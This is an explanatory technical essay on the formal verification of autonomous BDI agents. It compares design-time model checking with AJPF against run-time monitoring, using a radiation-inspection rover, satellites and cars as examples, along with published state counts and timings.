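# Verifying autonomous agents before deployment: design-time cost, run-time cost and frequent change

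## The argument for paying the cost before deployment

Verifying an autonomous agent means checking its behaviour against stated requirements. An autonomous agent is software that decides what to do and when, without a person approving each step. It may control a robot or a satellite, or act only on other software. Engineers can check an agent before deployment (design-time verification) or while it operates, one step or one run at a time (run-time verification). *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction, sorting 38 studies of agents built on large language models partly by whether the check comes before, during or after execution.

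Checking every possible behaviour of an agent can take a computer hours. The usual justification is that the check happens before release, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation. This argument is sound, but it addresses only run-time cost, which is one of several kinds of cost involved.

### An inspection rover and its agent

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste held in steel drums. The rover drives between waypoints and takes a radiation reading at each to assess whether the drums are intact. It avoids areas of high radiation where it can, and it must keep a given distance from the drums. If its sensors report an obstacle on the way to waypoint B, it gives up B and drives to waypoint C.

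Several layers of software control a machine like this. Conventional control programs handle the motors, and a neural network may classify camera images. In Luckcuck and colleagues' design, a separate program called a BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent chooses the next waypoint. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Each belief is a logical statement in the program's memory, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are technical terms and don't imply that the program has a mind.

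A programmer supplies the agent with plans, each with a trigger and a condition. For example, when the rover's goal is to take a reading at waypoint X, a plan might tell it to drive there if the agent believes that X is far enough from every drum. The agent seldom handles raw measurements. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that the control software monitors the exact values and alerts the agent when one crosses a threshold, usually with a yes or no. The agent therefore moves among separate, countable situations, which makes a complete search of its choices conceivable.

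What the search looks for is a property, a requirement in a form precise enough for a program to test. For the rover it could be:

□ ( **A** go_to(X) → **B** clear_of_drums(X) )

The square means "at all future moments", **A** means that the agent has just taken the action that follows, and **B** means that the agent believes the statement that follows. The whole formula means that whenever the agent sends the rover to a waypoint, it believes that the waypoint is far enough from the drums. The formula copies the form of one that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) for a car with adaptive cruise control, which accelerates only when it believes that the car in front is a safe distance away.

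A property of this kind concerns the agent's choices. If the rover's map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may drive too close to the real drum and still satisfy the formula. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit because they consider it impossible to verify a system together with its whole environment. They think it most important to establish that the agent never deliberately picks an option it believes to be unsafe. The map's accuracy is then checked separately, by testing the sensors and the software that reads them.

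### Searching every state

Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states of a system to see whether a property holds. A state of the rover's agent is its complete set of beliefs, goals and intentions at one moment. An ordinary model checker searches a simplified description of the system, called a model, while a program model checker explores the executions of the actual program. Luckcuck and colleagues have in mind the program model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which checks agents written in the BDI language GWENDOLEN. It runs them on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to each branching point and try the other branches.

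Such a search is exhaustive because it covers every behaviour that the program allows for the inputs under consideration, whereas a test covers only a sample. But the number of states can grow rapidly, a problem engineers call state explosion. Suppose that the rover's sensing software can report ten yes-or-no facts. Then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations can reach the agent whenever it takes in new information. If the agent also remembers which of ten waypoints it has visited, there are another 1,024 possible records. Any record might coincide with any combination of inputs, so there are up to 1,048,576 situations to consider, before counting goals and half-finished plans. Many of them may be unreachable in practice, but each further yes-or-no fact can double the total.

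### The premises

With these terms the argument takes four lines.

1. Checking every behaviour that the agent's program allows takes great computing effort.
2. Engineers do that work before they release the agent.
3. The program that they checked is the program that runs in operation, and no checker runs with it.
4. Therefore the check adds nothing to the time that the agent needs for a decision.

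Luckcuck and colleagues make most of this argument in one sentence. They write that AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, but does so "off-line, which does not impact the agent's performance". The title page of their paper is dated 20 October 2022, although the preprint server arXiv posted it only in June 2026. They mention the point in passing, as one benefit of giving the rover's decisions to a BDI agent, and the rover is a worked example on paper. The sentence describes how the tool works and is not based on a measurement, so its support has to come from the argument's premises.

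Good figures support the first premise. Dennis and colleagues checked an agent that had to bring a satellite into the middle position of a formation. When the thrusters were assumed reliable, the search covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a dual-core laptop. When any of three thrusters could break, it covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds. The two runs tested slightly different properties, since the second let the agent end up believing either that it was holding its position or that it had a broken thruster. Checking a stronger property, that the satellite would reach its position despite a fault, took 7 minutes and 19 seconds when only one thruster could break. When all three could break, the structure needed for the search became too large to build in reasonable time. Dennis and colleagues call the slowness of the technology their most urgent problem. A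 newer computer would shorten all of these runs, but the number of states would still multiply as more faults became possible.

The second premise is nearly true by definition. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2021) defines static verification, another name for design-time verification, as verification "performed prior to agent activation". According to the same paper, the set of possible events is often so large that nobody can compute all their combinations, so static techniques are then only partially applicable. The claim about speed still holds, because an incomplete check before release slows the agent no more than a complete one does, but the engineers get less assurance for their effort.

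A program model checker supports premise three. An engineer who has checked a separate model still has to show that the program behaves like the model, and errors can enter between the two. AJPF removes that step by checking the program itself. Luckcuck and colleagues add a small qualification in a footnote: GWENDOLEN programs execute as bytecode, the intermediate instructions of a Java virtual machine, whereas AJPF verifies the source code. The verified and deployed programs therefore have the same source, but the machinery that executes it needs separate grounds for trust. The checker's modified virtual machine exists to carry out the search, so the rover does not need it on patrol.

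The conclusion follows from premises two and three alone. Suppose the unchecked agent needs time *t* to reach a decision. After a design-time check it still needs *t*, however long the check took. With a run-time monitor, a component that watches the agent and reports or blocks violations, it needs *t* + *m*, where *m* is the delay that the monitor causes. The first premise explains why this difference matters. A search of more than an hour cannot fit between two decisions of a moving rover, so it can only be done earlier.

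### Four kinds of cost

Computing time is the most visible resource that verification uses, and the satellite figures measure it. Each run of the check uses this time on the developer's machines.

A model checker works automatically, but it takes skilled labour to tell it what to check. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls building specifications the bottleneck in applying most formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include model checking, and compares the skill required to that of writing good tests or simulations. For the rover, an engineer must decide what counts as far enough from a drum, list the facts that the sensing software can report, and put the requirement into logic. Dennis and colleagues selected the inputs for their examples by hand, but would like to automate the step so that no input is missed, which suggests that the labour is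 a source of error as well as expense.

Verification lead time is the calendar time from finishing a design change to finishing its verification. It includes computing, labour, waiting and repeated checks. When a check finds a fault, the program must be corrected and checked again. This happened with the satellite, where model checking exposed cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. The team added plans to handle these cases. A check that runs for an hour can therefore delay a release by much longer. Extra computers can shorten the searches, but they do little to reduce the time people spend working out what a failed check means.

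The remaining group covers the delay, energy and memory that each decision requires in operation. Run-time verification adds to these, while design-time verification does not affect them. According to Luckcuck, a monitor needs extra memory, processor time and possibly network bandwidth. On a battery-powered rover, the extra processor time also uses energy.

The time an agent saves by going without a monitor depends on the speed of the agent and the work the monitor does. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives timings for a framework that attaches monitors to agents. A one-step program took 0.22 milliseconds alone. The hooks that report its events added 0.70 milliseconds and a first monitor added 0.41, for a total of 1.33, six times the original. Those monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures exclude the time a real check would need. Delays of this size hardly matter for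 a slow agent. *AgentSpec* (2025), which describes run-time rules for agents built on language models, reports 1.42 milliseconds to read in a rule, compared with average running times of 25.4 seconds for agents that write code and 9.82 seconds for embodied agents. Some of its rules take much longer when they fire, because they wait for a person or a language model to examine the action. So the saving is real, but it may be only a few milliseconds for an agent that takes ten seconds over a task. It matters more for an agent that decides many times a second or whose monitor has a lot to compute.

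The conclusion in line four applies only to this last group. Verification still requires computing, labour and lead time, so "performance" in the sentence about AJPF has to mean the performance of the running agent. The argument establishes only that a program takes the same time to run whether or not it has been checked. It does not compare different kinds of agent, and a team that chooses GWENDOLEN because AJPF can check it also accepts the speed at which GWENDOLEN programs run.

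### The premise about a fixed design

A broader version of the argument is about money. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which covers the add-on capabilities of agents, says that "verification turns a recurring manual cost into a one-time engineering cost". One of the recurring costs is forensic work after an incident, when specialists spend days working out by hand whether the agent stayed within its permissions. This version is a stronger claim than the four lines, since it weighs the labour verification requires against the labour it saves. It also depends on the engineering cost being one-time.

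That word points to a premise that the numbered lines leave out, namely that the design stays fixed long enough to justify the check. The claim about decision time doesn't need this premise, but the decision to spend the money does, because the result of a check applies only to the program that was checked. If the operators of the waste store increase the required distance from the drums, or a programmer rewrites the rover's plan for detours, the earlier result describes an agent that is no longer in use. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in their method. After refining the agent, the engineer returns to the first step, the description of the agent's behaviour and inputs, on which the model checking depends.

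*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) states that the developer must prove the agent's behaviour again every time someone modifies its code. The paper expects the specification of a generally intelligent agent to change frequently, whereas a microprocessor's functional specification is generally stable once logic design begins. In some systems the agent itself makes the changes. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) studies agents that alter their plans during operation and re-verify them after each change. She looks for faster verification methods because the agents must still respond in time. For these agents, design and verification continue at run time, so verification delays their responses.

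Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how often the design changes and how much of the check must be repeated after each change. If the rover keeps the same plans for two years, one check covers every patrol in that time. If its plans change every week, it needs about a hundred checks over the same period, unless some earlier results carry over.

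## Running the exhaustive check before deployment

Each of those checks follows the same procedure, which Dennis and colleagues set out and applied to rescue robots, satellites and a car. An engineer separates the decision-making agent from the rest of the system, lists the inputs that can reach it, and writes the requirement as a formula about the agent's beliefs. A model checker then searches all the runs possible with those inputs for one that breaks the formula.

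### Isolating the agent and listing its inputs

On the satellite, a feedback controller operated the thrusters, a second program calculated routes, and a BDI agent decided what to do next. A translation layer between the agent and the other two turned measurements such as fuel pressure into statements the agent could use, such as "thruster x is broken". All sensor information reached the agent through this layer, so for the check the team could replace the thrusters, the orbital mechanics and the route calculations with a short program that only sends statements.

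A percept is a statement that reaches the agent from its sensors. To list the percepts, Dennis and colleagues read the code of the translation layer and noted every place where it adds or withdraws one. They found four kinds: the satellite is close to a position, a thruster is broken, a thruster is using a certain fuel line, and a route to a position is ready. Most of these take their values from short lists, such as three thrusters and eight entries for a position. Route names have no such list because the route program generates them as needed, but one placeholder was enough because the agent passes a name on without examining it.

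When agents exchange messages, the engineer reads the senders' code in the same way. The resulting list omits corrupted messages and messages from unknown senders, so the satellite results do not cover malicious agents.

During the check, the substitute program chooses percepts at random each time the agent acts. The model checker branches at every random choice and follows all the branches. It therefore covers every combination on the list without assuming how the world behaves, so an action may have its expected effect or no effect. Some combinations may never occur in practice. The check of the car, for instance, included cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether such cases are superfluous, since a faulty sensor could report both actions at once.

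Two simplifications limit the coverage. The team assumes that reasoning is instantaneous and only actions take time, so the percepts change only when the agent acts. The team also shortened the list of values for most runs because the full list produced too many combinations. In the single-satellite runs, the only position the agent could receive as input was the middle of the line. Dennis and colleagues print the permitted inputs beside each satellite result, and readers need them to judge the check because it is exhaustive only for those inputs.

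### Writing the property over beliefs

A safety requirement would ordinarily take the form □¬bad, meaning that at all future moments nothing bad is the case. Checking it requires a model of the world in which bad things can happen. Dennis and colleagues check this instead:

□ **B** ¬bad

The requirement that nothing bad ever happens becomes a requirement that, at all future moments, the agent believes nothing bad is happening. Requirements that something good eventually happens change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇**B** good, where ◇ means "at some future moment" and **B** means "the agent believes". Whether the agent holds a belief depends only on its internal state, which the checker can inspect.

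The position of the negation matters. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase their formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but strictly that is □¬**B** bad, a weaker requirement. If the inspection rover has no information about the drums, it satisfies the weaker formula because it does not believe that it is too close. It fails the stronger one, which requires it to believe that its distance is sufficient. An engineer who writes the weaker kind may therefore approve an agent that only lacks information. The rover's property is of the stronger kind, since it requires the belief clear_of_drums(X) whenever the agent sends the rover to X.

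The checker AJPF has its own language for such formulas. Besides **B** for beliefs and **A** for the latest action, it has **G** for goals, **I** for intentions and **P** for percepts that are true in the simulated surroundings. An agent counts as intending something when it has the goal and has selected a plan for it. The language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs. It also has no way to write "for every square", so a requirement about a grid of nine squares becomes nine requirements joined by "and".

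Assumptions about the world are added as further formulas. One of the rescue robots searches a grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. This does not show that the robot will find the person, so Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions: the sensors report a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is right about its own position, and the person stays still. A separate logic prover derived from these and the checked property that the robot will find the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person might move between squares and never share one with the robot. A rescue team may well doubt that assumption, but it can see that the result depends on it.

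### Searching for a violation

The agents in these studies are GWENDOLEN programs, run by an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter repeats a cycle in which the agent takes in percepts and messages, selects an intention, selects a plan whose conditions hold, and carries out steps of that plan. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for building such interpreters. They used it to write interpreters for two other BDI languages, SAAPL in about one week and GOAL in about two. They designed the toolkit for fast checking rather than fast execution, which can matter once the agent is in operation.

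AJPF runs the interpreter on the virtual machine of Java PathFinder, a general model checker for Java programs, and searches for a run that violates the property. It turns the negated property into an automaton, which follows a run and changes state according to what happens at each step. For the rover, the automaton needs only two states. It starts in "no violation so far" and moves to "violation" if the agent sends the rover to a waypoint without believing that the waypoint is clear. AJPF advances the agent and the automaton together and records both states. If it tries every branch and the automaton never reaches "violation", the property holds for all the listed inputs.

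A property with a diamond takes more work to check, because only an endless run in which the required event never happens can violate "eventually". With a finite number of states, an endless run must revisit a state, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which that event never happens. AJPF does this with Büchi automata, which are defined for infinite runs.

When the search finds a violation, AJPF returns the whole run as a counterexample. Suppose the rover's programmer wrote the detour plan too simply: "if there is an obstacle on the way to B, drive to C". AJPF would then return a counterexample like this:

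1. The agent has the goal of taking a reading at B.
2. The percepts report an obstacle on the way to B and do not report that C is clear of the drums.
3. The agent gives up B and sends the rover to C.
4. The automaton moves to "violation".

The engineer has to decide whether the plan is faulty, the property is too strict, or the percepts in step 2 are a combination that the sensors can never produce. Here the plan is at fault, because it lacks the condition that C must be clear. Adding the condition makes the safety property true, but the agent may then have no applicable plan when B is blocked and C is not clear. A rover that never moves still satisfies the safety property, so the check would expose this problem only with a second property, that the agent eventually believes it has taken a reading or reported a failure.

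### How quickly the combinations multiply

The rover's ten yes-or-no percepts allow 1,024 combinations at each reading. Three readings in a row allow 1,024³ sequences, or about 1.07 billion. An eleventh percept doubles the combinations and multiplies the sequences by eight, to about 8.6 billion.

Java PathFinder stores the states it has visited, because a checker that followed every sequence separately would soon become useless. Dennis and colleagues explain that the tool compares each new state with this history and backtracks when it finds a match, since it has already dealt with everything that can follow.

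The saving depends on what the agent remembers. If it keeps only its latest reading, and we ignore its goals and half-finished plans, it is in one of the same 1,024 states however many readings it has taken. From each state, the next reading can lead to any of the 1,024, so the search has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 transitions to try. The 1.07 billion sequences are all made up of these transitions, and the checker needs to follow each transition only once.

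If the agent instead remembers every reading in order, it can have any of 1.07 billion different memories after three readings, and matching removes none of them. Even a counter of the readings taken would prevent matching, because two otherwise identical states would differ in the count. If the counter never stopped, the search would never end. Java PathFinder therefore lets developers mark variables to ignore when comparing states. A marked variable must not influence the agent's choices, or the checker may skip behaviour it has not examined.

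AJPF saves further effort by treating some parts of the program, such as starting the agents, as single steps with no branching. It also generally tests the property only at the end of a complete reasoning cycle.

### Why checking the program is slower than checking a model

Dennis and colleagues compared three ways of checking one property of two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a five-by-five grid. SPIN, a widely used model checker, ran on a translation of the agents into its own modelling language and covered 333,413 states in 65 seconds. An earlier system based on Java PathFinder took 18 hours to cover 236,946 states, and AJPF took 9 hours to cover 23,655.

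AJPF handled a tenth as many states as its predecessor in half the time, so it took longer per state. SPIN handled roughly 5,100 states a second, the earlier system 3.7 and AJPF 0.7. Java PathFinder was changing over those years, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the two slower results are hard to compare, but they have no doubt that SPIN is faster.

The difference comes from the work needed to produce each new state. In a model, a step can be a line or two that changes a few values, and SPIN compiles the model into fast C code. AJPF has to execute every Java instruction the interpreter uses to read percepts, compare plans and update beliefs, on a virtual machine that is itself a Java program running on another virtual machine. The advantage of AJPF is that it checks the actual program. The SPIN check depended on a translation designed for a single agent language, and Dennis and colleagues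 describe building such translations as tedious and error-prone.

### Published states and running times

The most complete figures come from the 2014 journal version of the study by Dennis and colleagues, who ran the checks on a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The last column shows the number of states divided by the time.

| Agent | Property | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
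| Rescue robot, 3 × 3 grid | Believes it can leave only if it believes it has found the person or the area is empty | 52 | 31 s | 1.7 |
| Rescue robot, 6 × 6 grid | The same | 187 | 14 min 6 s | 0.2 |
| Satellite, no faults | Eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 s | 2.8 |
| Satellite, one thruster may break | The same, if the fault is repairable | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s | 5.1 |
| Satellite, three thrusters may break | Eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | 3.5 |
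| Leader of four satellites | After a square formation, eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s | 0.9 |
| Car in one lane | Accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s | 17 |
| Car changing lanes | Changes lane only if it believes that is safe | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s | 6.0 |

The three runs with a single satellite assume that the route program delivers a route and that following it brings the satellite into position.

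The number of states is a poor predictor of how long a check takes. The car in one lane has more than twice as many states as the satellite leader, yet its check took about a ninth as long. From the smallest rescue grid to the largest, the number of states grew by a factor of 3.6 and the running time by a factor of 27. Dennis and colleagues traced the growth in running time to the logical rules the robot uses to work out which squares it has not searched, which the GWENDOLEN interpreter handled inefficiently. A team that wants to estimate its verification lead time therefore needs a trial run with its own agent, since a count of percepts or states leaves out the work needed for each state.

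The single-lane car's agent has four yes-or-no percepts, so 16 combinations are possible at any moment. Dennis and colleagues list seven for the lane-changing car's agent, which makes 128. That is eight times as many combinations, but the number of states is only 17 percent higher. The two programs and properties also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the percepts, but it shows that a long list of inputs need not make a check infeasible.

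Adding agents makes an exhaustive check harder. In the contract and auction examples that Dennis and colleagues checked in 2011, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and none of the examples had more than a handful. When they checked the satellites as a group, they left out thruster failures to keep the search manageable. The size of the search also depends on the property being checked. For the same program of bidding agents, it ranged from 79 to 294 states.

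Checking agents one at a time can avoid part of this growth. In the rescue scenario, a second robot lifts the rubble after the first has reported a person. Checking both robots together covered 254 states in 78 seconds. Dennis and colleagues also checked separately that the searcher reports a person it has found, and that the lifter frees a person it has heard about. Those two checks covered 80 states in 25 seconds and, assuming that messages arrive, imply the same conclusion as the joint check. The engineer has to find the right statements to check for each agent, so this method saves some computing time but requires skilled labour.

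These measurements are all more than ten years old, so their ratios are more useful for planning than the absolute times.

### Exporting the model to a faster checker

AJPF spends much of its time executing the program to find out which states exist. For this reason, *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster) divides verification into two stages. In the first, AJPF runs the agent through all its branches without testing the property. It records a numbered list of states, the transitions between them, and whether each relevant statement, such as "the leader believes something bad has happened", is true in each state. In the second, SPIN checks the property on the resulting model. Because AJPF generates this model from the agent's actual code, nobody has to write it by hand.

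The experiment used a leader agent for four satellites and six properties of increasing complexity, on a 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. For the simplest property, AJPF alone took 5 minutes and 25 seconds, while the two stages together took 5 minutes and 19 seconds, of which SPIN used 2 seconds. For the fifth, AJPF alone took 9 minutes and 22 seconds and the two stages took 8 minutes and 37 seconds. On the sixth, AJPF alone ran out of memory for its call stack while building the automaton, but the two stages finished in 9 minutes and 13 seconds.

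Dennis and colleagues call the method marginally more efficient, which fits these figures. Building the model took at least 96 percent of the time in every two-stage run, and SPIN can speed up only the rest. They expect considerable savings if AJPF builds one model and SPIN checks every property on it.

Their measurements allow an estimate of that gain. AJPF took 36 minutes and 40 seconds to check the first five properties. The model for the sixth property contains the statements needed for all six, and AJPF built it in 8 minutes and 51 seconds. SPIN's six runs took 48 seconds in total. Building that one model and checking all six properties on it would therefore take about 9 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly a quarter of the time AJPF needed for five. The estimate assumes that SPIN would be about as fast on the shared model as on the separate ones, and that the agent's program stays the same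 throughout.

Exporting a model also has drawbacks. When AJPF tests an "eventually" property itself, it can stop exploring a branch as soon as the property is satisfied, but an exported model meant for several properties has to include the rest of the branch. A team that needs official certification may also have to show that both tools are reliable, separately and together, which Dennis and colleagues expect to be expensive.

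A second export leads to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Dennis and colleagues used it for an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a possible collision 90 percent of the time. They asked for the value of

P=? □ ( **P** collision → ◇ **A** evade )

which is the probability that the agent always responds to a possible collision by eventually taking evasive action. The first P asks for a probability and the second marks a percept. PRISM returned 90 percent, as one would expect when the radar is the only unreliable part. In a larger version, the aircraft also had to take off, communicate with air traffic control and follow instructions to land or change course. The figure fell to 30 percent. Much of that fall need not mean more collisions, because an aircraft that lands or changes course for another reason may have no need to evade. The formula counts evasive actions only,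 so a team that wants the risk of collision has to ask for that instead. Dennis and colleagues give no running times for the aircraft, since AJPF alone cannot answer questions about probability and offers nothing to compare with.

### Decisions and outcomes

Michael Winikoff, a researcher on agent systems, objected in 2010 that verification alone is too narrow a basis for assurance. People who rely on an agent want to know that it will behave acceptably where they use it. A proof shows only that the program satisfies a formula, and it can miss unacceptable behavior if the formula or the list of inputs is wrong or incomplete.

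Dennis and colleagues accept much of this, since their approach guarantees only the agent's decisions. For the remaining questions, Fisher and colleagues propose mathematical analysis and simulation of the control software, and tests of the hardware in real surroundings. They defend the limited guarantee by comparing the agent with people. We regard someone as acting safely if they considered the available information and competently made the safest choice they could see, even if an unforeseen event then causes harm. The guarantee also helps after an accident. If AJPF has shown that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, investigators have reason to look first for a false or missing belief.

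This is a good reply for a team that does the other work, but it does not help a team that treats a successful AJPF run as evidence about the whole machine. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because a competent driver who notices that the speedometer must be wrong can allow for it, whereas the agent has only the percepts and plans that its programmers gave it.

For the car, other researchers had already used a theorem prover for physical systems to prove that cars following certain rules do not collide. One rule is that a car may accelerate freely only if its distance from the car in front exceeds a value calculated from speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues then wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and, in its second version, follows the British rules for overtaking. Checking the agent with AJPF showed that these goals never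 lead it to accelerate without believing that its distance is safe. The earlier proof covers the rule and the AJPF check covers the agent's obedience to it, but neither covers the software that measures the distance and reports to the agent that it is safe. Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that this calculation is correct, and a manufacturer would have to establish that by other means.

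## Deciding what still has to be checked during operation

Some of those other means have to work while the car is on the road. A distance sensor that was accurate at the factory can later drift or get dirty, and a check that finished before release cannot detect this. The agent may also run more slowly because its developers chose a language that a model checker can handle. The argument from off-line checking leaves out both of these run-time effects.

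### What a checkable language costs the running agent

AJPF takes no time from the running agent, as Luckcuck and colleagues say, but the agent runs on software whose developers had AJPF in mind. Dennis and Farwer explain in *Gwendolen* that one purpose of the language was to test the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) and its link to the model checker. AIL prioritises fast checking over fast execution, so Dennis and colleagues optimised how it stores an agent's state for AJPF. An AIL interpreter can run without the checker, but it still stores the state in that form.

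A team that already has a fast interpreter doesn't have to replace it, because AJPF can also check programs on interpreters built without AIL. Those checks miss AIL's efficiency gains, so the team accepts a longer check before release to keep its speed in operation, as recommended in the original argument.

None of these works measures how much AIL slows an agent down. Dennis and colleagues timed the checks, not the running agents. *High-level reasoning while low-level actuation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures worst-case execution time and development time for C++, Java, the agent framework Jade, the BDI language Jason and two versions of Jason with fuzzy reasoning. It reports trade-offs between development effort and execution efficiency but does not include GWENDOLEN. A team considering GWENDOLEN therefore has to time its own plans on its own hardware, and the slowest decisions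 matter more than the average.

Whether a slower interpreter matters depends on the machine. If it adds half a second to each decision and the inspection rover drives for 40 seconds between waypoints, the patrol takes about 1 percent longer, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that half second. In profiling tests of BDI agents, execution time rose linearly with the number of beliefs and plans and polynomially with the number of percepts, so a short list of percepts helps the running agent as well as the check.

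Flexibility is easier to assess, because the restrictions are visible in the programs. The GWENDOLEN agent in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) visits a fixed number of waypoints because model checking requires it. If the operators of the waste store add a row of drums, a rover with this restriction has to be reprogrammed and checked again, even though it still chooses waypoints in the same way.

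GWENDOLEN also has little support for actions that take time. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), an agent can only suspend an intention until it acquires a certain belief, for instance that the rover has arrived. To make the rover abandon a drive that takes too long, the programmer has to supply a timer whose output reaches the agent as a percept. The same paper calls this treatment of actions largely typical of BDI languages, so a team probably loses little by switching from another one.

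Dennis and colleagues added the waiting instruction because Java PathFinder does not assume that every agent gets a turn. Without explicit sleeping, the checker would explore runs in which one agent acts forever and the others never act.

### A valid proof and an unsafe rover

The costs described so far come from choosing a language that can be checked. Others arise because a proof about an agent's beliefs depends on where those beliefs come from. Suppose the rover must stay at least 0.5 metres from every drum, and AJPF has shown that the rover never drives to a waypoint unless it believes the waypoint is clear.

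1. The map shows the nearest drum 0.6 metres from waypoint C.
2. A worker moves that drum 0.4 metres towards C, and nobody updates the map.
3. The sensing software compares C with the map and reports clear_of_drums(C).
4. The agent believes the report and sends the rover to C.
5. The rover stops 0.2 metres from the drum.

The property holds at every step because the agent believed that C was clear when it chose C. Checking the program again would give the same result. The error is in step 3, outside the program that AJPF examined.

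The rescue robot has the same weakness. As Dennis and colleagues point out, its agent cannot deduce that a person is present, so it relies on its sensors for that belief. The agent concludes that the area is empty once it believes every square is empty. If its camera fails and reports nothing in any square, the robot can search the whole grid, conclude that it is empty and leave a person behind. It would still satisfy the property AJPF checked about leaving.

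Actuators add further assumptions. A rover whose wheels slip on a wet floor may not be where its agent believes it is, even if the map is perfect.

### Watching an assumption with a monitor

To detect the moved drum, the rover needs a second source of information, because a monitor that used the map would repeat the map's error. A laser rangefinder can provide this, since it measures the distance to the nearest object without using the map. The monitor then checks the assumption that whenever the agent believes its surroundings are clear, the rangefinder also shows no object nearby.

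Engineers can turn this into a small automaton with four states: no contradiction, one contradiction, two contradictions in a row, and alarm. Each reading that contradicts the belief moves the automaton one state closer to the alarm, and a reading that agrees with the belief returns it to the first state. Once it reaches the alarm state, it stays there until someone resets it. Requiring three contradictions in a row prevents a single bad reading from stopping the patrol.

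The monitor needs to store only the current state and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and event. Here the table has eight entries. For each event, the monitor looks up one entry and updates the current state, so its work per event stays the same however long the patrol lasts. AJPF also uses automata, but it has to combine them with every branch of the agent's program, whereas the monitor follows only the run that takes place.

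At ten readings a second, waiting for the three readings can delay the alarm by up to 0.3 seconds after the rover comes too close. At 0.5 metres per second the rover travels 15 centimetres in that time, so the monitor has to use a limit larger than 0.5 metres, with a further allowance for braking. A larger limit produces more false alarms because the rangefinder also reacts to walls and people.

An alarm is useful only if something responds to it. The simplest way to arrange this is to pass the alarm to the agent as another percept, such as "the map is unreliable", and to write a plan that stops the rover and calls an operator. AJPF must then check the agent again with twice as many combinations of percepts, so the monitor adds work at design time as well as during operation.

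#### What one run can establish

A monitor can report a violation of "the rover always stays clear" as soon as one occurs, but it can never confirm the property during operation, because the next event might violate it. For "the rover eventually takes a reading", a monitor can confirm the property after one reading but can never report a violation, because a reading might still follow. Engineers usually add a deadline to such a requirement, such as "within ten minutes", so that a monitor can detect both success and failure.

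A monitor also cannot show what would have happened on another route. A year of patrols without an alarm gives no evidence of how the rover would behave on a detour it never had to take. A design-time check of the agent covers that detour if the percepts leading to it were on the list used for the check.

#### What monitoring adds to the running time

A monitor's processor load is the number of events per second multiplied by the processing time for each. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, the reporting hooks and a first monitor together added 1.11 milliseconds to a one-step program. If every rangefinder reading took that long, ten readings a second would occupy about 1.1 percent of one processor. A thousand readings a second would need 1.11 seconds of processing every second, so the monitor would fall steadily behind. The look-up takes only a few instructions, so nearly all of the time would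 go into reporting events and calling the monitor. A team can reduce that time by filtering readings before they reach the monitor, for example by passing on only those under two metres.

Some requirements need many copies of a monitor. If the rover must inspect each of 200 drums within a week, the monitoring software has to track 200 deadlines and match every event to the right one.

Whether these checks delay a decision depends on where and when the monitor runs. If it must approve each action, the agent waits for the result. If it runs alongside the agent on a spare processor, the agent does not wait, but the report may come after the action. The system can also store events to be examined after the patrol. This uses storage but no decision time, and it cannot prevent problems on that patrol.

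Work done before release can reduce the monitoring needed during operation. AJPF has already shown that the agent drives only to waypoints it believes to be clear, so a monitor for that property would be redundant unless the team distrusts the interpreter or the hardware. There is no such proof that the agent's beliefs match the rangefinder readings, so a monitor for that is worth the overhead.

### LISA: the same model before and after release

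A monitor reacts to what has already happened. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) wanted an agent that could also calculate the likely results of its plans while running. In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, they simplified Jason into an architecture called the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA).

In each reasoning cycle, a Jason agent selects one event, one plan for it, and one intention to advance by one action. Other events and plans wait, so a model of the agent has to represent them. LISA handles all new events at once and advances every active plan. It also treats goals as beliefs. Both changes reduce the number of states in the model. LISA gives up features in exchange, but it isn't obviously slower, since it does more in each cycle.

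The disadvantage is that two plans can now issue conflicting actions at the same moment, such as "go left" and "go right". Developers need to check for this before release.

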